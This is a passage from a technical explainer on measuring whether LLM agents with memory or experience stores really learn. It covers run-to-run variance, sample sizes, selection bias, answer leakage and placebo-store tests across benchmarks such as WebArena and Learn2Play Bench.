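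The published standard deviations between runs are 1.98 points without a store and 3.34 with ReasoningBank, which match a formula that divides by the number of runs. The usual estimate divides by one less than the number of runs, and with only three runs this raises the figures to 2.4 and 4.1 points. The 2.4 points without a store are compatible with the 1.8 expected from independent episodes, but the 4.1 points with ReasoningBank are more than twice the expected value.

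A shared store can produce such an increase even if it links the episodes only weakly. Let $v$ be the average variance of a repeated episode, $T$ the number of episodes, and $\rho$ the average correlation between the results of two episodes in the same run. Then the variance of the run's score is

$$\frac{v}{T}\big(1 + (T-1)\rho\big)$$

With 180 episodes, a correlation of 0.02 between episodes raises the standard deviation from 1.8 to 3.9 points. This correlation is too weak to notice by comparing pairs of episodes, but it is enough to account for nearly all of ReasoningBank's variation.

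### How many runs a 3-point gain requires

On the GitLab tasks in the default order, ReasoningBank beat the agent without a store by 5.4 points. With three runs each, the standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.4^2 + 4.1^2}{3}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

or 2.2 with the standard deviations as published. The gain is twice its standard error. With only three runs, though, the standard deviations are themselves uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval stretches from about −3 to +14 points. A tester who treated all 540 episodes per agent as independent would get a standard error of only 1.5 points and call the gain conclusive.

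The number of runs needed to detect a true gain of $\delta$ points is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2)}{\delta^2}$$

for each agent, where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations without and with the store. The constant 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists. For a gain of 3 points, this gives $7.84 \times (2.4^2 + 4.1^2)/9$, or about 20 runs per agent. The published standard deviations would give 14.

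The calculation applies only to these 180 tasks in this order. It assumes that the runs are independent, that their scores follow a normal distribution, and that the estimated standard deviations are correct. The last assumption is the weakest. After six runs, the corrected estimates were 1.6 and 3.1 points. With those values, only 11 runs per agent would be needed. The gain after six runs was 4.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.4, so ReasoningBank probably helps on GitLab in the default order. On the tasks that span several sites, it scored 5.9 points lower than the baseline.

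Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. For agents without stores, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement requires 9 runs per agent and a 1-point improvement 36, assuming their median standard deviation of 1.5 points. These runs needn't be expensive with a small model. A full WebArena run without a store cost Ye and colleagues about $25, so 40 runs on the GitLab tasks alone would cost roughly $220, plus the cost of the store's extra tokens.

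### Pairing by task and order

A tester can reduce the variation by pairing, which means giving both agents the same tasks in the same order in each run. Let $d_r$ be the on-off gap in run $r$, the average score with the store minus the average without it. The estimated gain is the mean of $d_1, \dots, d_R$ over $R$ runs, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{R}$. Pairing helps because agents built on similar models tend to fail the same tasks. In Wang's example, two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's programming problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores pairing, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points if the tester also averages over many repeated answers.

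Pairing reduces the number of runs needed, but repeated runs are still necessary because pairing doesn't cancel the luck involved in building a store. Pairing helps most when each run uses a new sample or order of tasks, or when a tester compares two stores. In the order experiment by Lin and colleagues, SkillOpt's score minus SkillBoost's was +5.8, −9.7 and +0.3 points in the three orders. The mean difference is −1.2 points with a standard error of 4.6, so there is no evidence that either method is better.

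The bootstrap is another way to estimate the uncertainty. With ten paired runs, a program draws ten of the differences $d_r$ at random, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the means form the confidence interval. The program must draw whole runs, because drawing individual episodes would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

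The bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs. If three differences all favour the store, every resampled mean does too, and the interval excludes zero. But three differences all have the same sign 25% of the time even if the store has no effect. With six runs, this happens about 3% of the time.

Comparing the baseline with itself is another useful check. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged model twice on 200 mathematics problems, and it appeared to have learned six and forgotten nine. If two groups of runs without a store differ by three points, a three-point gain with a store is weak evidence of learning.

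### Lucky wording

Stored entries become part of the agent's prompt, and models are sensitive to how a prompt is worded. According to *MEMO*, tiny changes to the instructions can change which agent wins a game. After the same episode, the shop's agent might write "open the full order history" in one run and "check the complete record before answering" in another. One version may score higher on these 200 requests, although the agent learned the same thing in both runs. The wording of the instructions for writing entries, and of the sentence that introduces the entries in the prompt, can also raise the score by chance. If a developer has tried many wordings for the agent with the store and only one for the baseline, the measured gain includes the effect of that search.

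Choosing the best-scoring version makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a store, and each measured score differs from the true one by a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Some versions will look better than others, and the developer picks the highest. On average, its score exceeds the true value by

$$\kappa_K\,\sigma = 1.87 \times 3 \approx 5.6 \text{ points}$$

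where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four versions, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. Trying just four versions therefore produces an apparent gain of about 3 points from nothing. In practice, versions tested on the same tasks share some of their luck, and only the part that differs between them counts towards $\sigma$.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) extends the calculation to versions that really differ in quality. If the true scores have standard deviation $s$ and the errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average version is $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. With $s = 2$ and $\sigma = 3$, the best of 20 versions appears to lead by 6.7 points. About 2.1 of these points are real, so choosing the winner was worthwhile, but its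 score overstates the benefit threefold.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in GEPA, a program that generates many versions of an instruction and returns the one with the best score on a validation set. With 16 validation questions, the instruction it chose for sorting bank customers' queries seemed to improve accuracy by 18.8 points, but the gain on 600 held-out questions was 1.2 points. With 256 validation questions, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points on each of three tasks.

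### Fresh tests, rewordings and independent stores

The simplest remedy is to retest the winner and the baseline on held-out tasks. In 12 optimisation runs in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best prompt in the archive seemed to be 0.021 better, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the one the program had returned. When the researchers picked the best prompt on one half of the test data and compared the two prompts on the other half, the difference was −0.001.

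Testing on a small set of unused questions can remove the bias in a reported gain, but the gain remains uncertain. In experiments where models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions. This corrected the average overstatement and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains developers report from stored experiences.

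Rewording the stored entries tests whether a gain depends on a lucky phrase. The tester freezes the store, has a model rewrite its entries in several ways without changing the advice, and tests every version. The tester then reports the average, because picking the best version would bring back the selection effect. If the gain disappears in most versions, it came from the phrasing. If it remains, the content may be responsible, although only a placebo store can rule out an effect of simply adding text. Five rewordings of one store still count as one store in the analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise groups rewordings by question and resamples whole questions, not single rewordings.

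Estimating how a method performs in general requires stores built in independent runs, preferably with different task orders. Suppose the true quality of a method's stores varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and repeated tests of the same store vary with a standard deviation of 2. Testing 12 stores once each gives an average score with a standard error of 1.0 point. Testing two stores six times each takes the same number of tests but gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Building the extra stores takes more work, but further tests of the same two stores could not bring the standard error below 2.1.

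## Leaked answers, repeated tasks and knowledge the model already had

A gain can persist across repeated runs, task orders and rewordings even if the agent has learned nothing general. Suppose requests 41 and 160 both ask the shop's agent for the best-selling products in March. If the note from request 41 contains the list, the agent can copy it to answer request 160. It will do so in every run, so repeating the run won't reveal the problem.

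Such copying is useful while the answer is still correct, but it is no evidence of how well the agent handles requests it has never seen. The table lists five ways a score can rise without new, general learning.

| Route | When the gain is legitimate | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The same task returns, and its answer is in the store | Users repeat requests and the answer still holds | Change the names and values |
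| Tasks share a template | Real requests are equally alike | Keep each template entirely in the learning tasks or entirely in the test |
| Correct answers or grading rules reach the model that writes the lessons | Someone will supply the same corrections in real use | Withhold the true feedback, and search the store for answers |
| The developer tuned the method on the test tasks | Never, for a claim about new tasks | Write new tasks after fixing the method |
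| The model knew the material from training | The user only wants a better result, whatever its source | Use newly invented rules, or give the no-store agent a fixed hint |

The tester changes the values by altering the orders in the shop's database, then asks for the best sellers again. An agent that learned where to find the report will give the new list, while one that copies its note will give the old one. Tuning on the test tasks is harder to detect because it may leave no trace in the store. A developer who reads the failures on 200 requests and adjusts the agent's instructions until those failures disappear has put information about the requests into the harness.

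Song and colleagues examined 752 searches of their store, Hippo, for a relevant entry during WebArena tasks. In 363 of them (48%), Hippo already held an entry from a task with the same template. Comparing the gain on those tasks with the gain on the other 389 would show how much of the improvement depends on near copies.

Even when tasks are split by template, the test tasks can be too similar to earlier ones. After a question about the price range of Canon photo printers, Hippo stored a lesson on searching the whole catalogue and excluding accessories. Two later tasks had a different template number but also involved finding a brand's price range in the same shop. With the lesson, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at each task. Without a store, it never succeeded at the first and succeeded once at the second.

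### Different questions with the same answer

Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, audited their own agent, which rewrites database code from Oracle's dialect into PostgreSQL's. They had checked that no Oracle snippet appeared in both the training and test sets. But their matching program had paired 1,833 Oracle snippets with only 664 different PostgreSQL examples, so different snippets often had the same reference answer. For 72% of the test snippets, the reference answer also appeared in the training data.

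The score measures how closely an output matches its reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. The store raised it by 0.015 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.025). On the 103 test snippets with unshared answers, the gain was 0.002 (−0.008 to 0.011). A program that copied the reference of the most similar training snippet, without using a language model, scored 0.222, while the best system with a language model scored 0.163.

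The researchers then made a new split that kept all snippets with the same reference together. The copying program's score fell to 0.119. The store's gain was 0.005 (−0.003 to 0.017) when each group of snippets with the same reference counted equally. When each snippet counted equally instead, 88% of the gain came from one reference that 42 test snippets shared.

The last interval still includes a gain of 0.015, so the audit removed the evidence for learning but didn't prove that the agent learned nothing. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean better code, because the references are documentation examples on the same topic, not exact translations. The audit's method is useful well beyond databases. For any claim that an agent learned, Grynets and colleagues now also require that the gain remain on tasks whose answers never occurred in training and that the agent beat the copying program.

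### Lessons from a judge with the answer key

On WebArena, Hippo's judge is a language model that receives the log of each attempt, the correct answer and the official result. It writes a diagnosis of each attempt, and further model calls turn the diagnoses into lessons. Their prompts forbid copying names, dates or numbers from the task, but a diagnosis can still reveal how the benchmark grades attempts.

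This happened with a question about a customer's spending on food in March 2023, which the agent got wrong in all eight attempts. According to the diagnoses, it had left out a cake topper and part of the shipping charges. The lesson stored from this was to count related accessories and each item's share of the shipping. A later task was to find how much the customer had spent on home decoration on 29 January. Without a store, all eight attempts gave $260.69, the price of the item. With the lesson, all eight gave $265.69, which the checker accepted. That amount includes half of a $10 shipping charge for two items.

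Either figure is a reasonable answer. The agent had learned a convention of the people who wrote the benchmark, and the convention didn't transfer reliably. On another spending question, the same lesson led the agent to divide shipping equally, which the checker rejected, and all eight attempts failed. An agent could legitimately learn such a convention in an office where the manager explains how to count shipping. In a test, the agents with and without a store should both get that explanation, or neither should.

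Searching the store for answers would catch cruder leaks but not this lesson, which contains no figure from either task. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a system that edits an agent's harness, a separate model checks whether a proposed edit contains failed questions together with their correct answers. The system rejects the edit if the leakage score is above a threshold.

Leaked answers can also lower scores. In an earlier version of Hippo, the model that wrote the lessons could see the correct answers. One task asked for repositories that the user had contributed to and that had more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was "N/A". The lesson advised answering "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks that did have an answer, the agent retrieved this lesson, answered "N/A" and failed all 24 attempts. A later version hid the answer field from the model that wrote the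 lessons and excluded lucky successes. Its lesson explained how to sort the projects by stars, and all 24 attempts succeeded. Because this version made both changes at once, hiding the answers may not explain all of the improvement.

The most direct way to test whether leaked answers explain a gain is to remove the true feedback. Hippo was tested this way on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 81.5% of the tasks without a store and 88.5% with Hippo. The judge had no access to the correct patch or the official result, so answers leaked by the judge can't explain the gain.

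On WebArena, Song and colleagues replaced the judge's diagnoses with plain labels of success or failure. Success rates fell by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the site, or about a fifth to two thirds of Hippo's gain on each. The drop probably overstates the effect of leaked grading rules, because the diagnoses also contained legitimate help, such as noting that the agent had stopped a search too early.

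### Task 742 and four similar tasks

One of Hippo's examples uses GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Task 742 asks the agent to create a private project called "planner" and add two people, Abishek and Vinta. The agent succeeded in one of eight attempts using entries already in the store. Hippo then compared the attempts and wrote a new lesson, noting that a link labelled "Invite team members and collaborators" leads to documentation and doesn't add anyone, and explaining how to submit the invitation.

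The harness retrieved this lesson for tasks 743, 744, 745 and 746. The agent had failed all eight attempts at each task without a store, but it succeeded in all eight with Hippo.

Chance can't plausibly explain 32 successes against 32 failures. Extra attempts can't either, since eight attempts without a store all failed. The lesson also covers a misleading link that the model didn't get past by itself, which is the kind of local fact a store is good for. A company whose staff set up such projects every week would benefit from it.

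The example is weak evidence of broader learning, however. The five tasks almost certainly come from one template and differ in little more than names, so the four successes are close to a single result. All 32 attempts used the same lesson, so they don't show how often Hippo writes one this good. The example was also selected. Across all 180 GitLab tasks, Hippo raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 67.9% to 73.3%.

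The published excerpts of the lesson contain nothing that looks like a leaked answer, but the judge had the official results when it diagnosed the failures. A stronger test would withhold those results from the judge and set a different task that needs the same control, such as adding a colleague to an existing project.

### A program that solves the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gave two models 100 of these puzzles in sequence. A model updated the store before or after each puzzle, depending on the version, without seeing any correct answers.

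| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, no store | 10% | 12% |
| Detailed prompt, empty store | 19% | 10% |
| Detailed prompt, similar past cases added verbatim | 6% | 11% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, cumulative | 93% | 14% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, with retrieval | 99% | 14% |

Early in the sequence, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination of numbers and operations. The agent stored the program and used it for almost every later puzzle. Claude kept doing the arithmetic by hand and gained very little.

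Leaked answers don't explain GPT-4o's gain, because the store received no correct answers and the program calculates a new solution for each puzzle. The model can also check its own work by testing whether an expression equals 24. The program should therefore work equally well on puzzles with new numbers.

The improvement is learning, but of a narrow kind that depends heavily on prior knowledge. GPT-4o could write a program that tries every combination before it saw the first puzzle, and the detailed prompt already encouraged it to write and run code. The store apparently led the model to write such a program every time instead of occasionally. A fixed instruction to write one might achieve the same without a store. If it did, the only benefit of experience would have been to find that instruction. All 100 puzzles also have the same form, so the result doesn't show whether the store would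 help with other kinds of problem.

The detailed prompt accounts for much of the gain on some other tasks. In one, the model fills in missing operators, as in "1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6". GPT-4o scored 50% with the short prompt, 88% with the detailed prompt and an empty store, and 99% to 100% with Dynamic Cheatsheet. On 133 competition mathematics problems, Claude scored 6.7%, 30.1% and up to 40.6% under the same conditions. About two thirds of Claude's rise therefore came from the detailed prompt, without any stored experience. Someone who compared only the first and last scores would attribute the whole rise to the store.

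Dynamic Cheatsheet did not beat the baseline on the single-turn tasks that Wei and colleagues used, possibly because few of those tasks have one program that solves every problem in them.

### Learn2Play Bench: 20 games with unfamiliar rules

Models know a great deal about online shops, programming and mathematics, so a gain on such tasks may come from recalling that knowledge at the right moment. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Learn2Play Bench* by designing 20 text-based games with new hidden rules, some deliberately counterintuitive. In an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't. In another, the player chooses dishes for a king and has to work out his tastes from what he accepts and refuses. Each game describes the situation, lists the possible actions and calculates a score at the end.

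Ten games are fixed, meaning every episode has the same map, recipes or characters. In the other ten, details such as the menu or the guests change between episodes while the underlying rules stay the same. The 15 normal games last five episodes each. The five harder ones last ten episodes and each count three times as much, so each group makes up half of the overall result. Every agent plays three trials of each game and starts each trial with no experience. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is the known maximum in 14 games and a partial or estimated maximum in the other six.

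The table shows eleven models in OpenCode, a coding harness that lets the agent write files and run programs. The learning gain is calculated from the first two or three episodes and the last two or three.

| Model | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2 | +19.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | +25.2 |
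| Kimi K3 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 39.9 | +10.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.2 | +14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | +9.2 |

All eleven improved. The standard deviation of the gains between trials was about 3 to 6 points, so Qwen's small lead over GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence of a real difference, but both clearly improved more than GPT-5 Mini. The harness also affected the gains. Opus 5 gained 27.1 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, and 21.3 in OpenCode.

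Li and colleagues also tested three models with different kinds of store and without one. Each table cell gives the learning gain, with the average score in brackets. EvoTest, one of the methods, revises the agent's prompt and a small helper program between episodes.

| What the agent keeps between episodes | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 (31.9) | −5.1 (36.6) | −0.1 (30.5) |
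| Complete histories | +16.9 (48.0) | +11.4 (48.2) | +5.9 (37.3) |
| Reflexion | +14.8 (40.4) | +11.6 (48.8) | +3.6 (34.4) |
| ReasoningBank | +8.3 (40.1) | +12.3 (45.3) | −0.4 (32.5) |
| EvoTest | +1.8 (48.0) | +9.4 (51.3) | +7.4 (31.8) |
| AWM | +4.8 (37.0) | +0.7 (37.8) | −2.9 (28.9) |

The agents that kept nothing did not improve, which is good evidence that experience caused most of the gains in the other rows. Opus 5 scored −5.1 without stored experience. It had nothing to forget, so the decline must come from chance or from harder later episodes. Compared with keeping nothing, keeping complete histories raised the learning gain by about 16.5 points for both Opus 5 and Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra has no such baseline, but judging by the other two models, most of its 23.8 points probably came from experience.

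Agents can still use some prior knowledge when the rules are unfamiliar. Those that kept nothing between episodes still earned 30% to 37% of the reference score through general reasoning and exploration within each episode.

Averaged over the three models, complete histories had the largest learning gain, at +11.4, compared with +10.0 for Reflexion and +6.7 for ReasoningBank. But with Opus 5, both Reflexion and ReasoningBank gained slightly more than complete histories, so condensing experience brought no consistent advantage. Li and colleagues suggest that a summary can turn weak evidence into a firm rule, while the full record lets the agent reconsider. In a game about making gems, one failed combination led EvoTest to forbid many others, including one that would have worked.

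With Opus 5, complete histories also used more tokens than Reflexion, at 3.52 million per episode compared with 0.52 million. They may be less practical for a shop with 200 requests than for five or ten short games.

For the games with changing details, Li and colleagues also ran a second version that repeated one instance for ten episodes, to find out how much learning depends on exact repetition. The table shows the learning slope in points per episode.

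| Model in OpenCode | Same instance | Changing instances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |

Six of the seven models learned more slowly when the instances changed. Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell by more than half, so much of its improvement on the repeated instance probably came from remembering what had worked there. In the tenth episode of the office game, Opus 5 used a rule from earlier episodes to infer each new boss's preferences from the boss's desk, and scored the maximum of 137 points. Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

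The smaller differences could be chance. An Opus 5 agent that kept nothing should have a true slope of zero on the repeated instance, but its measured slope was −0.49. Opus 5's drop of 0.59 in the table and Qwen's rise of 0.41 are about the same size.

Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. Their average score was 31.2 and their learning gain was +10.4, both lower than those of most models. Averaged across games, the best player's peak score was 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Opus 5.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. This comparison favours the humans because their figure uses only the best of more than 20 players in each game, while each agent's figure is an average over three trials.

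The main comparison uses only one fixed seed per game template. The seed is the number that determines details such as the layout, characters and hidden parameters. The three trials therefore show how much an agent's play varies, but not how its results would change with another map or a king with different tastes. A model whose first guess happens to suit the king can benefit in all three trials. More seeds would address this, and longer trials would show whether improvement continues beyond ten episodes. The games will also need replacing over time, because later models may train on published descriptions of the rules.

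## Testing whether the content of the store causes the gain

Even if a gain holds up in repeated runs, on unfamiliar rules and after a search for leaked answers, it may not come from the stored lessons. The mere presence of added text, or an instruction to think about it, could make the agent work more carefully. A tester can check for this with a *placebo store*, which has the same form and size as the real store but has had its useful content removed or replaced.

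With a placebo, the gain splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{s_{\text{store}} - s_{\text{none}}}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{(s_{\text{store}} - s_{\text{placebo}})}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{placebo}} - s_{\text{none}})}_{\text{added text}}$$

Suppose the shop's agent solves 50% of requests without a store, 56% with a placebo and 58% with its real notes. The gain is eight points, but only two come from the content of the notes. A tester needs all three scores because a placebo can also lower the agent's score. If the irrelevant notes distract the agent and it solves only 45% of requests, the real notes will score 13 points higher than the placebo, but only eight points higher than no store.

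*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends comparing condensed experience with the raw log. A condensed lesson might help only because it repeats a useful detail from an earlier attempt, in which case the log would supply the same detail without any condensing.

### Five ways to damage an entry

The table shows an invented entry about a customer's first purchase. The heading above it and its place in the prompt never change.

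| Version | Text under "Lessons from similar tasks" | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Open "My Account". Open the full order history. Go to the last page. Report the oldest date. | – |
| Empty | (nothing) | The heading alone is not enough |
| Shuffled | Go to the last page. Report the oldest date. Open "My Account". Open the full order history. | The agent uses the order of the steps |
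| Corrupted | Open "My Account". Open the wish list. Go to the first page. Report the newest date. | The agent follows the details |
| Irrelevant | Open the product page. Open the reviews. Sort them by rating. Count those with one star. | The entry has to suit the task |
| Filler | `### @@@ %%% ### @@@ %%% ### @@@ %%%` | The text has to mean something |

Plausible errors in a memory store can do more harm than random text. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent with a text memory. Altering details at a rate of 40% lowered the agent's recall from 76% to 60%, while random text at the same rate left it at 76%. The altered details were probably harder for the model to detect because they looked like facts.

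*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested how memories affect which news outlets AI agents cite, using an irrelevant memory about houseplants as a placebo. The placebo caused no detectable change on average across six models. A memory that the user was a Democrat shifted the citations to the left compared with the placebo, so the memory's content caused the shift.

### Four stores, 13 models and nine sets of tasks

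*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied all five kinds of damage to experience stores. The tasks included household chores, websites, mathematics and exam questions. Of the stores tested, ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory (which serves teams of agents) supply both raw and condensed experience, while ReasoningBank supplies only condensed experience.

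The table shows G-Memory's results on 134 household tasks with the model Qwen3-235B. G-Memory's raw records come partly from a supplied collection and partly from the agents' own episodes.

| Change to the store | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| Agents' own raw records emptied | 71.6% |
| Supplied raw records replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| Condensed lessons replaced with filler | 77.6% |

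The agents completed 41 fewer tasks with the irrelevant records and one fewer with the filler. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own records lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%, while damaged lessons again made little difference. ExpeL showed a similar contrast. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it answered 53% of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly with intact lessons and between 47% and 56% with damaged ones.

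ReasoningBank is the more important test because it has no raw records that could make up for damaged lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four WebArena sites tested, but replacing them with corrupted, irrelevant or filler ones caused only slight losses or small gains. Damaged lessons also had little consistent effect with Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Pro.

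Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents rely on raw experience but often ignore the content of condensed experience. This fits the results of Learn2Play Bench, where complete histories produced a larger average learning gain than distilled lessons. Part of ReasoningBank's benefit could come from its instruction to discuss each entry at every step, if the damaged versions kept that instruction.

The severity of the damage differed between the two kinds of experience, though. In the paper's sample of a corrupted lesson, error markers replace a few words but most of the advice remains readable, so an agent could still follow it. The irrelevant and filler lessons are also much shorter than the original, so length wasn't held constant. The sample of an irrelevant raw record, by contrast, is misleading because it pairs a question about a birthplace with searches for two mathematicians and the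 answer "yes". An agent that imitated it could do worse than one with no example. Part of the contrast between raw and condensed experience may therefore come from how the researchers damaged each.

### What an unchanged average can hide

The paper defines an agent as using its experience faithfully if changing the experience changes the agent's behaviour. However, the paper's main results are success rates, which can stay the same even when behaviour changes a great deal. If the real lessons help the agent succeed at ten tasks but cause it to fail ten others, its success rate will be the same as if it had ignored them.

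The paper shows signs of such offsetting effects. Zhao and colleagues classified tasks that the agent solved without ReasoningBank's lessons but failed with them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the published percentages imply at least 31 such cases on the shopping site, which has 187 tasks. Since the lessons raised the site's overall score, the agent must have solved even more tasks only with the lessons. If each case is a different task, the result changed on at least a third of the tasks. Some of those changes are due to chance, but in one published case the agent cited a stored lesson as its reason for not opening an order's details.

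*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a similar finding by Tank and Nama (2026), who compared agents with and without written skills in nearly 6,000 runs. The best skills helped mainly because they caused fewer failures on tasks the agent could already do, which the net change in success does not show. A placebo test should therefore report how many tasks each version solved that the other did not, and how often the agent's actions differed between versions.

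Low statistical power is another problem. If the result changes on a third of 187 tasks, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 4.2 points. A comparison on one site could then easily miss a true loss of eight points, about as large as ReasoningBank's original gain. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs or significance tests. The similar pattern across models and sites makes a large effect of content unlikely, but the comparisons could have missed a small one.

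### "No significant difference" and equivalence

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. For example, *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the small model Gemma 3-4B, one trained to use retrieved records and one trained without records. Each version solved four of 64 science tasks. The difference was zero, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −7.8 to +7.8 percentage points, so the result is also compatible with the records more than doubling the success rate.

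Before the experiment, the tester chooses an equivalence margin $m$, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The two versions count as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss of $m$ or more and one to rule out a gain of $m$ or more. If a store adds eight points, passing the test with a two-point margin would show that its content accounts for at most a quarter of the gain.

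G-Memory's result with filler would not pass such a test. If, of the 134 tasks, the agents solved 14 only with the real lessons and 13 only with filler, the filler's score would be 0.7 points lower, with a 90% interval from about −7.1 to +5.6 points. That interval rules out a loss of ten points but not one of five. If real lessons and filler gave different results on a fifth of tasks, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within three points would require about 1,900 pairs of independent episodes.

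### Three explanations and a reply

Zhao and colleagues suggest that condensed lessons are often too vague or don't fit the task. Such lessons can distract the agent from its goal, lead it to rely on a wrong assumption about the website, or make it stop checking too early. Distraction accounted for 79% of the classified failures on the shopping site with Qwen3-32B and 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

As an example of distraction, Zhao and colleagues present the case in which the agent cited a lesson. A customer asked about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent followed the lesson's advice not to open an order's details if the total was visible, and the evaluator marked its answer wrong. Without the lesson, the agent opened the details of a different order and passed. But another example in the paper dates that order to May 2023, so the evaluator may have rejected the right answer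 and accepted the wrong one. Either way, the agent clearly did not ignore the lesson.

Zhao and colleagues' next explanation is that models give too little weight to condensed text. They estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output, using the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Condensed lessons had little influence in any layer of the model, and the current episode's log dominated the later layers. But they measured this just before the agent's last action, and advice on where to start looking could have influenced the agent's actions many steps earlier.

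Prior knowledge is the remaining explanation. On two sets of 100 questions that require combining several facts, ExpeL with Qwen3-32B scored 62% and 48% with its stored experience intact. With any kind of damage to the raw or condensed experience, it scored 63% to 65% on the first set and 43% to 47% on the second, so the model apparently needed neither form of experience. A placebo test reveals little in such cases, because the store may not have produced a gain.

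Song and colleagues, who developed Hippo, take up the first explanation and argue that the problem is overly general guidance rather than stores as such. Hippo's lessons include when they apply, which steps to take and how to recognise that the task is complete. For example, the lesson about GitLab's misleading invitation link includes an instruction to check afterwards that every requested person appears in the members list.

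Their own comparison gives this reply some support. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64.2% of WebArena tasks without a store, 61.3% with a store of lessons from separate attempts, and 70.1% with a store of lessons from comparing several attempts at the same task. Both stores simply added new entries to old ones. So the way the lessons were written mattered, although the two stores may also have differed in the number and length of their entries.

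A finding by Zhao and colleagues suggests the opposite. In ExpeL, the same model writes the lessons and later uses them, so larger models should write better ones. Yet damaging the lessons made little difference with Qwen3 models of any size. Larger models might still write vague lessons if the prompt asks for general advice. Replacing Hippo's specific lessons with filler of the same length would directly test whether their content causes the gain. If Song and colleagues are right, most of the gain should disappear.

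### Matching, mismatched and empty stores

Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues varied the raw records available to Ministral 3-8B, a small model, on 61 household tasks from ALFWorld and 64 science tasks from ScienceWorld. They tested a frozen version and a version trained to use retrieved records. The training used only easier types of task, and the mismatched records come from those same types. The table shows success rates over three runs.

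| Records available | ALFWorld, frozen | ALFWorld, trained | ScienceWorld, frozen | ScienceWorld, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, from a scripted expert | 44.3% | 91.8% | 20.3% | 47.9% |
| Five matching records per task type | 36.1% | 83.6% | 22.9% | 54.7% |
| Matching, from a larger model | 44.3% | 90.2% | 26.6% | 38.0% |
| Mismatched | 8.7% | 41.5% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| The agent's own first attempt | 0.0% | 60.7% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
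| None | 0.0% | 30.6% | 4.7% | 3.1% |

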